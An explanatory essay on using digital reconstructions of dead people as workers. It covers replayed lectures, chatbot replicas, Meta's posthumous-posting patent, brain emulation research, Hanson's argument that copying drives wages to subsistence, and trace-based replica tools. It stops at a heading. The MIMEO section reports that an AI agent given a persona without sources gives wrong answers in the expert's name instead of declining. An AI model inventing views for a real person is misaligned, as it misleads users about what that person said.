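# Reconstructing and copying the dead as digital workers

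## What it means to put the reconstructed dead to work

Digital reconstruction of the dead means building a computer system from what a dead person left behind, so that it talks, writes or acts as that person did. The source is usually the person's *traces*, meaning their writings, messages, recordings and work files, and other people's descriptions of them. It could in principle be a preserved brain, though nobody has yet built a system from one. Most existing systems serve mourners, audiences or political campaigns. A stranger possibility is using them as labor. A *reconstructed worker* is any system built from a dead person's brain or traces and used for work, whether or not it is conscious.

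People already speak of the dead "working", but they mean different things by it. A university may replay lectures that a professor recorded before he died. A company may build a program that imitates a dead person and use it to do something new. An employer may also, though so far only in theory, run a copy of a dead person's mind, which might have experiences of its own. These cases differ in what does the work and in whether it can have experiences.

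### Replaying a recording

In early 2021 Aaron Ansuini, a student at Concordia University in Montreal, was taking an online course called "From Realism to Abstraction in Canadian Art". When he looked up the lecturer's email address to ask about an art collector mentioned in the course, he found an "In Memoriam" page. François-Marc Gagnon, the art historian in the videos, had died on 28 March 2019, according to The Concordian's *An eConcordia class is continuing to use online course content*. CTV News reported that Concordia had asked him years earlier to develop the class.

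The course did have a living instructor, Marco Deyasi, another art historian. He described his role as giving students individual feedback on their written work while they learned from the recordings. The explanations Gagnon had recorded before his death still reached new students, but recordings could not answer a question like Ansuini's. Anything that called for a response to a particular student fell to Deyasi.

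A Concordia spokesperson told The Concordian that the lectures were a teaching tool, like a textbook. Ansuini thought the comparison belittled the relationship between teacher and student. CJME reported that the university then changed the information it gave the class and apologized for how it had handled the course. Unions saw a wider risk to academics' intellectual property in recorded teaching, according to Times Higher Education's *Dead professor's course alerts faculty to Covid-era rights* (2021). The textbook comparison holds in one relevant respect, since the videos contained only what Gagnon had said himself.

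Elaine Kasket, a cyberpsychologist who studies what happens to people's data after death, discusses the Gagnon course in an essay for the University of Helsinki and applies Karl Marx's phrase "dead labour" to cases like it. Marx meant the machinery, tools and infrastructure that earlier generations built and that still underpin the work and profit of the living. Kasket suggests that digital remains play the same part in a knowledge economy. A recorded lecture fits that description well, because it is the product of a dead person's work and can be played without anyone doing that work again.

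A dead performer's likeness is a slightly different case, because the dead person supplies an appearance and a reputation while living people perform and make the new footage. Kasket's examples include BASE Hologram's three-year world tour of a Whitney Houston hologram and Peter Cushing's posthumous appearance in the 2016 film *Rogue One*. For both recordings and likenesses, the open questions are who controls the material and whether the person agreed to this use of it.

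### Using a replica

A *replica* is a reconstructed worker that imitates a person and that nobody claims has experiences. All present-day reconstructed workers are replicas. Unlike recordings, they produce new output. StoryFile, a Californian company, offers interactive video interviews that play only answers the subject recorded in advance. Project December, which invites its customers to "simulate the dead", generates new text in reply. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes both services as part of one growing trade. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) uses its title as the term for AI agents that represent a deceased person.

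How much of a person a replica needs to reproduce depends on the job. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* recounts how SenseTime, a Chinese technology company, trained an AI on voice and video recordings of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, and had the clone deliver a speech months after his death. The speech required his voice and manner, but advising the company would require his judgment. Hossein Rahnama, an entrepreneur, has aimed for replicas that can advise. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that he was building avatars of chief executives so that they could act as virtual consultants after death. Kasket imagines that an AI trained on a famous academic's published work, correspondence, notes and recorded talks could be a serious competitor to a newly qualified lecturer. Concordia did not build such a replica of Gagnon. Some employers now build replicas of staff who have left, which is a more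 direct test of whether a replica can reproduce a person's skill.

The best-known plan for large-scale replicas would mainly reproduce people's social media activity, not their skills. Malwarebytes' *Meta patents AI that could keep you posting from beyond the grave* (2026) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, filed for a patent on "Simulation of a user of a social networking system using a language model" in November 2023, and that the US patent office granted it on 30 December 2025. The system would train a language model on a user's posts, comments, chats, voice messages and likes. When the user took a long break from the site or died, it would respond to other users in their place, in the news feed, private messages and even simulated audio or video calls. *AI to Die for*, an account of the patent by the law firm Lerner David, contrasts static memorial pages with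 this system, which generates new content in real time.

Bosworth's reasoning in the patent is openly commercial. He wrote that an inactive account affects other users' experience, and that the effect is "much more severe and permanent" when the account's owner is dead. Kasket, interviewed by Munis (2026) in *Want to live forever?*, read this as treating a user's death as an engagement problem. On that reading, the dead person's work would be to keep their friends on the site. Meta says it has "no plans to move forward with this example", and companies patent many things they never build. Microsoft filed for a patent in 2017 on chatbots that draw on a person's "social data", and also said it had no plans to develop the technology.

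Most real cases so far have been smaller. *Artificially alive* (Divon and Pentzold, 2025) analyzes 50 cases of AI "resurrection" ("more than 50" in the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive*) from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia, and sorts them into three modes. *Spectacularization* is the restaging of famous dead people as entertainment, such as new performances by Whitney Houston or Freddie Mercury. In *sociopoliticization*, people bring back victims of violence for political or commemorative ends. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People* gives the example of a man killed in a road rage incident whose AI likeness gave testimony in court. *Mundanization* is the everyday version, in which relatives talk with a dead parent, partner or child through a chatbot or synthetic media. A collection of cases like this can show what kinds of things people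 do with the dead, but it is a poor guide to how often they do each.

Divon and Pentzold use the term *spectral labor* for the practice of extracting, circulating and making money from the data, likeness and emotional pull of the dead without their consent. This is a broad use of "labor", since only the entertainers in their scheme do anything close to their old jobs. A chatbot of someone's mother, for example, does not practice the mother's profession. The concept fits the use of the dead as raw material better than their use as staff, and whether either use is exploitative is a separate question. Divon told 404 Media that most of the cases were custom projects by families, advocacy groups, museums or startups. He thinks Meta's patent might be a turning point because it would build simulations of the dead into the platform itself.

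Using a replica as a worker raises the question of whether it reproduces the person's ability or only their style. Another question is why an employer would want a particular dead person when the general AI model underneath the replica can already do much of the work.

### Employing a mind that may be conscious

The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version of the remaining possibility in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson imagines that researchers can model small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, well enough to predict how each unit responds to its neighbors. They can also take a real brain apart and record every unit, along with its state and connections. A computer running the whole model should then respond to inputs as the original brain would, even if its makers don't know how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares this to moving a program onto a new machine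 without understanding the program. He called the result an upload. The more common word now is *emulation*, meaning a computer model of a particular brain, built by scanning its structure, that behaves as that brain would.

Hanson granted that some people would doubt whether an upload feels anything. He replied that an upload must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original, and that many people would therefore believe it does. That is a prediction about opinion and doesn't settle whether an upload feels anything. But it is enough to separate uploads from Gagnon's lectures or a Meta chatbot, because an employer could not rule out that an upload minds the work.

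Hanson was thinking of volunteers who would accept the destruction of their brains to become uploads. A dead person's preserved brain would go through much the same procedure later. Hanson expected copying to push wages down, because copies of a trained worker could start work at once. Questions about whether such a worker should be paid, whether it is free or owned, whether it is exploited and who could speak for it become fully serious only if it may have a mind, and no reconstructed worker has one today.

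### Two routes to a reconstructed worker

*Trace-based reconstruction* infers a model of a particular person from the traces they left, without a brain scan. The builder typically starts with a *base model*, a general AI model that already handles language, and fits it to the person's material. In June 2022 Rohit Prasad, head scientist of Amazon's Alexa, showed a conference audience the voice assistant reading *The Wizard of Oz* to a boy in his dead grandmother's voice. Kasket reports that this took less than a minute of sample audio. A minute of audio is obviously not enough to reconstruct a person, but it is harder to say what a much larger archive would be enough for.

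*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary doesn't contain enough information to identify the brain that produced it, because many different brains could have produced the same diary.

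This is a strong argument against the idea that a diary could bring back a mind. It is a weaker argument against a useful replica, since many jobs don't draw on childhood memories. The more of a person's working skill that also went unrecorded, the more the argument applies to a replica too.

Emulation needs a brain, and preferably a brain that someone studied while its owner was alive. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the sequence:

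1. Researchers record neural activity in the living animal or person, to learn how the neurons behave.
2. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, image the sections, and trace each neuron and its connections. The resulting wiring map is a *connectome*.
3. They build a computer model on that map and tune it until its activity matches the recordings.

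This order is a problem for anyone hoping to employ the dead, because a person who died without such recordings leaves only the material for the middle step. Nectome, an American startup, is working to preserve that material with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which combines chemical fixation with cold storage. A 2015 study found that the method preserved fine neural structure in the brains of rabbits and pigs. As Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* notes, the method does not keep a brain working or restore its activity. The hope is that future technology could read some of the stored information from the preserved structure. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems, so this hope depends on research that nobody has done yet.

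As of late 2026, the most publicized work in emulation concerns the fruit fly. In March the startup Eon Systems announced an "upload" of a fly, a virtual insect that walks, grooms and feeds under the control of a model of the fly's brain. The model builds on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, using a map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) explains that only the wiring and the number of contacts were measured. Another model predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and the modelers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) says "we have not uploaded flies" in its discussion of a later wave of fly-brain demonstrations.

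Researchers are still far from copying a human brain. The largest piece mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimeter, and at the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, and the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The essay is fairly optimistic, but it still puts the first human brain on a computer decades away.

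The phrase "digital twin" can make the field sound more advanced than it is. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University announced a project in November 2026 to build a digital twin of the human brain from about 14,000 hours of imaging, which it plans to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The main instruments are functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which work from outside the skull. Zanichelli and colleagues set functional MRI aside for emulation because it cannot pick out single neurons. The Stanford model may teach neuroscientists a lot about how human brains respond, but it would not be a working copy of any participant.

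## How copying workers drives wages toward subsistence

Each skilled human worker takes a childhood and a long education to produce. In a 1994 essay, Hanson asks what happens to pay when someone can duplicate a trained worker as quickly as a factory can build a computer. His reasoning would apply equally to a conscious reconstruction of a dead person, which is still hypothetical. Only parts of it apply to existing replicas, because they have no view about what pay they would accept.

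### Hanson's argument

Hanson imagines an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start without them. For simplicity, Hanson first supposes that she doesn't care whether more people like her exist, so she only has to judge whether the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could earn a lawyer's wages at once, so the answer depends on whether those wages cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy has to borrow money for its hardware and repay it from its earnings.

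She therefore has a minimum expected income at which she will agree to be copied. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that, she keeps agreeing, and each copy adds to the supply of lawyers. The supply can grow as fast as factories can build hardware and lenders will finance it. Wages fall until they reach her minimum.

Most emulations might refuse to be copied on these terms, but Hanson thought this would make little difference. A few willing *templates*, each a reconstructed or scanned person from whom many copies are made, could fill the market if there were enough of them that they couldn't conspire to keep wages up. Wages for the whole profession would then drop to near the lowest that any capable template would accept. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of all lawyers would be copies of one person.

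Wages would also fall, though more slowly, in trades that no emulation has learned yet. If the wage covers an emulation's subsistence plus the cost of learning the trade, someone can profitably lend it the money to train. Hanson expected some obstacles. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time, and early emulations without ordinary bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. A large family of near-identical minds might also do badly at creative work.

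At this stage, wages can fall only as low as the most willing template will accept. That could be well above the *subsistence wage*, which for a copied worker is pay that just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep it needs to run. Hanson conceded that few people who would make productive emulations would work for that little now, but he thought selection would push wages down to it. A template who accepts lower pay can fill more jobs and so leaves more copies, and copies inherit a template's values far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay. Before long, most of the workforce would be copies of people who value life even when it is hard or short.

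In Hanson's account, selection favors whatever brings a line of copies the best long-run financial return. Copies would keep the comforts that make them productive and lose the rest, so he didn't expect them to become as poor as possible.

This second half of the argument is more speculative than the first. Supply and demand alone would push wages down to the lowest acceptable level, but wages would fall to subsistence only if the templates included people who would work for a bare living. The dead who could be reconstructed might be a small group selected by accident. If none of them would accept so little, wages could stop falling well above subsistence, at least until values drifted.

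### The wage rule

Hanson later put the result as a rule with three parts, in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In symbols it comes to:

w = h + T/(N × H) + p

Here w is the hourly wage and h is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware. T is the cost of training one worker for the job, N is the number of copies made from that worker, and H is the number of hours each copy works. Finally, p is the extra pay needed to get two productive templates to compete for the same kind of job.

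Suppose that p is zero, hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $2 million, and each copy works 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. These invented figures illustrate how quickly the training cost per hour of work falls as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | Training cost per hour worked | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $102 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $2.10 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.0001 | $2.00 |

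Under this rule, talent would add very little to a worker's pay. A brilliant engineer who was reconstructed and copied a million times could end up earning a janitor's wage. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a passage about this from Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Copying would make the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay that people now get for being smarter or healthier would disappear. Wages would still vary to cover the cost of training. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer be more expensive.

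The hardware term depends on how much the worker rests. A copy that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware all day, so at $2 an hour, each working hour costs $6. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs only $2 per working hour. Hanson told io9 that this saving is so large that most emulated workers would be short-lived copies of this kind. The $2 in the example therefore applies only to a worker that never rests, and a subsistence wage may not cover time to sleep.

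### Can copies hold out for more?

Once there are a million copies, any wage noticeably above $2 has to come from p, which depends on whether copies can avoid undercutting one another. The passage Caplan quotes on Econlib assumes they have not organized to do so. In 1994, though, Hanson thought some families of copies (all the copies of one template) might decide centrally how many to make. They could then charge well above the cost of running one more copy, as software companies do.

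On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended a version of this against readers' objections. The family pays for a copy's training and marketing and takes a fraction of its wages in return. A copy that owes this fraction has to turn down jobs that pay only enough for subsistence.

One commenter replied that no contract enforces itself. If someone auctions spare computing time, a copy that will otherwise stop running should bid everything it could earn, and the threat of punishment will hardly deter it. Copies of a single defector can then undercut the rest of the family, and the wage falls to the cost of the hardware. Hanson answered that families need such contracts to cover their fixed costs, and that families without them go bankrupt and disappear.

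Hanson's answer explains how a family could recover its training costs, the middle term of the rule, but it doesn't show that the family could collect much more, because another family with an equally good template can offer the same work at cost. The commenter recalled Hanson putting wages at about double the hardware cost. In the example above, a family of 50 copies would need exactly that, $4 an hour, to break even on training, while a family of a million would need to fix prices to get it. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, says emulations could restrain wage competition somewhat, though less than they want. The reviewer then asks whether this leaves wages 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence. With $2 hardware, those wages would be $3.00 and $2.02 an hour, and the argument doesn't establish which is more likely.

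A surplus also might not reach the copies doing the work. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that whoever controls the family decides how to spend the surplus. Hanson had calculated how much extra leisure the best workers could afford, and agreed that it wasn't obvious they would get it.

### Public traces and price-fixing

A family can only restrict supply if outsiders can't make the same worker. For a worker made from a brain scan, that depends mostly on security. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson predicted that emulations would be obsessed with mind theft, partly because a stolen copy could compete with the original and wipe out the investment in its training.

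Trace-based reconstruction creates a harder problem because, if a dead engineer's value lies in her books and published lectures, a second company can rebuild her from the same material without stealing a file. The closest case in Hanson's talk is what he called an open source emulation, a person who lets anyone copy them for the price of the hardware. Other workers can then charge more than that price only for what they do better. Reconstruction from public traces would put a dead person in roughly the same position as the open source emulation, without anyone having asked them.

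This would weaken price-fixing without ending it. A rival has to pay for its own reconstruction, so the first company can still charge a premium if it is too small for a rival to recover that cost. Suppose rebuilding the engineer costs $10 million and a rival expects to sell 20 million hours of her work, from a thousand copies working 20,000 hours each. The premium could then reach about 50 cents an hour. It would be smaller in a bigger market, where the rival could spread the cost over more hours.

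A rival's larger obstacle is that many useful traces aren't public. An employer may hold years of internal messages and project files, and anything the reconstruction learns after it starts work is private too. Competition would therefore lower the price of the abilities that can be reconstructed from public traces, but whoever holds the private traces could still charge for the rest. None of this requires the reconstruction to be conscious, so it applies to replicas as well.

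### Scarce inputs

Hanson expected an economy of emulations to double in size every month. Caplan's main economic objection, in a second piece on Econlib, is that bottlenecks could prevent this. He thinks zoning alone could be enough, even without shortages of natural resources and good locations, and he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

That objection is reasonable about the speed of the change, since wages fall slowly if copies arrive slowly. It is a weaker reason to think copied workers would end up better off. If a shortage of chips or electricity raises the cost of running a copy from $2 an hour to $20, the copy has to earn $20 an hour to keep running, and all of it goes to the suppliers of chips and electricity.

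Jobs also depend on one another. A million extra lawyers aren't much use without clients, courts and offices. A formal model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that every job done well raises the value of the others. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where they have the biggest advantage, and human wages rise along with the economy. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs, and wages eventually fall because computers replace human work more than they add to its value.

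In the simplest version of the model, output is Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, where A is technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor includes humans and machines that can replace them. Once such machines are worth building, investors keep adding them until the machines earn the same return as ordinary computers. With steady interest rates, this ties wages to the price of computers. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so a $40 wage would fall to $1.25 in a decade. The economy would double every 18 months, compared with every 16 years before.

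His exception is work that people want only humans to do, such as personal service for customers who like the status of a human servant. If the owners of capital value such work enough, human wages can keep rising with the economy. A reconstructed worker might not benefit, because customers who insist on a human may not accept an emulation.

### Wage laws and taxes

Hanson said in the io9 interview that minimum wage laws could raise copies' pay, but he expected them to put a country at a disadvantage against places without them. He also thought businesspeople would evade the law by running hidden copies of themselves. If the minimum wage were $10 an hour and hardware cost $2 an hour, they would gain $8 an hour from each copy. Hanson thought stopping this might take draconian enforcement.

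Large-scale evasion might be harder than Hanson suggests. In the same interview, he pictures most emulations living in a few huge, hot cities packed with computers, with cooling pipes taking up about half the volume, and an inspector could find such cities. Competition between countries is the more serious difficulty, since computer-based office work can move to wherever the law is weakest. Hanson also told io9 that he assumed light regulation partly because it is easier to analyze, so his prediction of low wages assumes that governments do little.

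A tax of $3 an hour on copies would raise the price of a copied worker from $2 to $5 but, unlike a minimum wage, would give the copy none of the increase. Human competitors and whoever received the proceeds would benefit. Hanson preferred such a tax to a ban because total wealth would still grow faster than in a world without emulations. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, it would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich". He also thought especially heavy taxes might be unwise, since the best way to keep the peace was to let emulations integrate fully into society.

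### Recent models of full automation

Economists now ask a similar question about AI in general, and they disagree about whether human wages would fall at all. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, and treats its arrival as a huge increase in the supply of labor. If output is Y = A L^a K^b, a competitive wage equals the output one more worker adds, which is a A L^(a−1) K^b.

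Some illustrative numbers make it easier to see what drives the result. Let a be 0.6, and let labor grow a hundredfold.

- If capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to about 16 percent of its old level.
- If capital also grows a hundredfold and b is 0.4, the wage doesn't change.
- If land is a third input that nobody can increase, so that b is only 0.3, the wage falls to about 63 percent.

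Barnett thinks technological progress could hold wages up for many years, but he doesn't expect it to do so forever, because technology has physical limits and investment can't create more land. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are his judgment and don't come from the equations.

Philip Trammell, another economist, argues that wages could go either way, and that people with strong opinions often overlook the assumptions behind them. One is whether doubling every input would double output (constant returns to scale) or produce less than double (decreasing returns). Another is whether machines replace human labor perfectly or still complement it a little. His results, for the case where nothing else changes, are as follows:

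| Returns to scale | Machines still complement labor a little | Machines replace labor perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell's best example is a robot that can do your job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The robot lowers wages across the whole economy only if returns are decreasing, for example because people and robots crowd onto the same limited resources. Under constant returns, the price of a kilowatt-hour will reflect the value of the work it can do. In Hanson's growth model, machines replace labor perfectly and returns diminish, which are the two features that make wages fall in this table.

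Trammell considers constant returns a fair approximation for now, because natural resources take only a small share of spending. Barnett's pessimism is mainly about a much later period, when land and energy limit production, so the two disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Trammell also describes how wages could fall under constant returns. If technology improves faster for machines that work alone than for tools that people use, investors move money out of the tools, and workers become less productive.

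Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated in 2024 that wages would stagnate at a low level if full automation made machines perfect substitutes for human labor. Their method changes one parameter of the production function and holds another fixed. Trammell objects that they could just as well have held a different quantity fixed, which would give a different answer. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice.

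*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) comes closest to Hanson's rule. In its model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skill. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes ten units of computing power, and each unit could produce $5 of output elsewhere, that person earns up to $50 an hour. Restrepo also shows that total human wages would be no lower than before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If wages were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they did before. The proof fails if the zone needs land or other finite resources that the AGI economy could also use.

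Most of this disagreement makes no difference to a copied worker. A human who earns $50 because computing power is expensive can keep the money. An emulation that needs those ten units to do the same work also earns $50 but owes all of it to whoever owns the computers, so even a high wage can be a subsistence wage.

### If AI systems are the copyable workers

Hanson's 1994 scenario depends on emulation arriving before human-level AI. In the io9 interview, he said he expected this because veteran AI researchers had typically told him that their subfields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, reaching human-level AI would take two to four centuries. AI has since progressed much faster. Trace-based reconstruction also reverses Hanson's order because it runs on a base model. Anyone who can build a highly capable reconstruction this way must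 already have a highly capable AI.

Much of the argument still holds for AI systems that aren't emulations. In his 2012 talk, Hanson separated the consequences of having any worker that a factory can make and copy from those specific to emulations. Trained copies, rapid growth in their number and falling wages are in the first group. As in the lawyer example, an employer can train one AI system and run a million instances.

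The steps about willingness don't apply to an AI system. Its owner decides how many instances to run, so nobody has to find a system that considers a hard life worth living. The argument also no longer involves families of copies bargaining over their pay, and p depends on how hard AI companies compete with one another.

Cheap AI would also limit what reconstructed workers could earn. If an AI system does an hour's worth of legal work for $1, an emulation that costs $2 to run can't support itself by doing the same work. Hanson thought that human-level AI at competitive hardware costs would end the era of emulations. Competition could then push copied workers' wages below subsistence, and employers wouldn't use the dead as workers on a large scale unless they wanted something that only a particular dead person could supply.

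### Who gains

In Hanson's scenario, wealth can grow rapidly while wages fall because the number of workers grows faster than wages fall. If pay drops to a twentieth while the workforce grows a thousandfold, the total wage bill is still 50 times larger. The workers keep very little of it, however. In the example with a thousand copies at $2.10 an hour, the copies together earn $42 million over their careers. The owners of the hardware and its power supply get $40 million and whoever paid for the training gets $2 million, which leaves nothing for the copies.

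Ordinary humans could do very well if they own part of the emulation economy. Hanson argued in 1994 that someone with a typical mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, could stop working and keep getting richer. Caplan largely agrees. In *What the Future Holds*, published on Bet On It, he describes a shared conclusion that intelligent machines will earn only their subsistence while humans consume far more, because humans will own much more than their labor.

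That claim is about humans as a group, but people with only their work to sell would lose their income, and Hanson told io9 that they "may or may not get charity". Inequality among owners could grow too. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) says that accumulating capital has had a natural limit until now, since hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Full automation removes the need for hands, and Patel's summary says that ever-increasing inequality will probably follow.

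A reconstructed person would be in a worse financial position than almost any living human. Their property will usually have gone to heirs long ago, and the copies Hanson describes start with nothing or in debt for their own hardware. Dourado explains in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that, by Hanson's argument, people who own no capital live at subsistence.

The usual remedy is redistribution. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favor a tax-funded basic income for a world in which all national income goes to the owners of capital. Restrepo also mentions a universal income, as well as treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either could work for humans, whose numbers change slowly, but paying every copy would be much harder to sustain. If the payment exceeded the cost of running a copy, it would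 fund more copies, and the money would eventually run out unless someone limited the copying.

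## Whether the ability to work survives reconstruction

Hanson assumes in his wage argument that a copy of a contract lawyer can practice law. This is true by definition of an emulation, but not necessarily of a trace-based reconstruction, which might be able to quote everything a dead lawyer published and still give advice that would have horrified her.

Being able to do someone's job also covers several different things. Take a structural engineer who spent thirty years reviewing bridge designs. A company that employed a reconstruction of her might want any of the following:

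- what she said, such as her published views on welded joints
- her manner, down to the blunt emails
- the decisions she would have made about designs she never saw, which is *judgment transfer*
- her *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that she could use but couldn't fully put into words, such as sensing that a drawing was wrong before she knew why
- the drive and temperament to check the fortieth drawing as carefully as the first

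An employer would mostly be paying for judgment, tacit knowledge and drive, but researchers have had more success measuring whether a replica knows what a person said and sounds like them. Most of their subjects are living people, who can give the right answers for comparison, so this section has to use results from the living as a proxy for the dead.

### Building a replica from work files

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program of the same name that turns a colleague's records into a work replica. The motivating case is a teammate who leaves and takes their standards and judgment with them. The program produces a *skill*, a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load when a task requires it. The base model doesn't change, but reads the files much as a new employee might read a handover note.

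The process has five steps:

1. The user names the person, adds a short profile if they want to, and supplies the traces. The program can import chats from Slack, WeChat and the Chinese office platforms Feishu and DingTalk, as well as email archives, PDFs and screenshots.
2. A language model analyzes the traces along two tracks. One extracts work methods, standards and rules of thumb. The other extracts the person's way of communicating.
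3. The program writes a capability file, work.md, and a behavior file, persona.md. It also combines them into a single skill, but the user can run either half alone.
4. The user installs the folder in an agent such as Claude Code or Codex.
5. The user corrects mistakes in ordinary language, and the program saves each corrected version so that the user can go back to an earlier one.

Keeping the two files separate is sensible. Zhou and colleagues think many persona systems fail because they mix factual knowledge, procedural judgment and tone. The capability file for a programmer who reviewed code might include rules for checking authentication, input validation and exposure of sensitive data before minor problems. An employer could use those rules without making the agent talk like the programmer.

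Corrections to a replica are harder to trust when the person is dead. If a user types "she would push back here", the program makes a lasting change to the replica. A company could check that change with a former employee who is still alive, but if she is dead, its accuracy depends on the memory of whoever is typing. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can build in an editor's bias and make disputed traces look more settled than they are.

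They don't claim that the skills faithfully reproduce anyone or improve anyone's work, and they report no results on real tasks. They report about 18,500 stars on GitHub, which hosts the program, and a public gallery of 215 skills, but say that such counts don't measure performance.

When a human resources specialist left a gaming company in Shandong province, China, the company trained an AI replica on the specialist's chat logs, work documents and professional habits, according to *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (City News Service, 2026). The replica answers routine questions, drafts invitations and makes spreadsheets. Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that it greets staff as the former employee's digital avatar and invites them to ask questions at any time. The specialist had agreed to this and found it "kind of fun".

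A colleague who still worked there called the replica "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions. The Jerusalem Post describes the project as an internal test and gives the colleague's verdict as "a bit clumsy". One anonymous remark about one trial is weak evidence. Even a very positive review would have shown little about whether the specialist's own skill had survived, because a general AI model can draft an invitation or fill in a spreadsheet without anyone's chat logs. The case started an argument about workers' rights over such data.

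Caixin Global (2026) calls the technique skill distillation. In machine learning, the term means transferring particular abilities from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". The comparison makes the replica sound better than it is, because engineers who distill a model can query the teacher as often as they like, while the Shandong company had only the messages and files that the specialist happened to leave. The company could still have phoned the specialist to ask about the gaps, which is impossible when the employee is dead.

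Workers can also spoil the traces on purpose. City News Service describes a tool called anti-distill.skill, which produces documents that look complete but contain nothing useful for a model to learn. If someone used it throughout their career, a replica built from their documents would be poor despite the huge size of the archive.

### Knowing what the person said

Traces work best here, because a written archive contains a person's statements. The most informative test is in *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026). Kassis works for K-Dense, which makes the tool he tested, and he wrote the tasks and answer keys himself. But his results don't especially favor the tool, which makes them easier to believe.

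Given only a person's name, MIMEO searches for their essays, talks, interviews, papers and other public material, and keeps up to 25 sources by default. It then extracts principles and quotations, merges the ones that repeat, and writes a file for an agent to load. Kassis's sample command builds a file on Richard Feynman, a physicist who died in 1988, but the four experts in his main tests are living AI researchers: Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean.

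The tool also compares each quotation with the saved text of its source. In eight trial builds, this check removed 41 of 311 quotations. When Kassis switched it off and rebuilt three of the files, two of the 36 quotations were invented. With the check on, none of the 34 was invented, though one had the wrong source. A replica of a dead person needs this kind of check even more, because the dead can't complain about invented quotations.

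Kassis asked a commercial AI agent 20 obscure questions about the experts' views, each with an answer that appeared in only one source. With the MIMEO files, the agent answered all 20 correctly. He also tried it with no file, with a one-line instruction naming the expert, and with a profile another model had written from memory. It got no more than 10 right in any of these conditions. A simple keyword search through the sources MIMEO had saved produced 15 to 17 correct answers.

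The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Kassis wrote each question from an item in the material MIMEO had used to write the file. As he points out, the file was therefore almost bound to contain the answer. Nineteen of the 20 questions asked for a signature phrase or quotation. The comparison with keyword search is more useful, but the gap of three to five questions is too small to be statistically clear. A company with a dead expert's papers might do nearly as well by making them searchable.

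Instructing a model to be someone seems to encourage it to guess. With no file, the agent declined to answer when it didn't know, but with a persona and no sources, it gave wrong answers in the expert's name on one to four of the 20 questions, depending on the persona and the grader. Asked what He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, for example, it named residual connections. The recorded answer was that what a deep network learns can transfer to other tasks.

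Most of the dead are much less famous than these four. In a smaller follow-up with three lesser-known researchers, the agent answered 17 of 18 questions with the MIMEO file and 6 or 7 without it. If a dead engineer doesn't appear in the base model's training data, nearly everything personal in her replica would have to come from her traces.

### Sounding like the person

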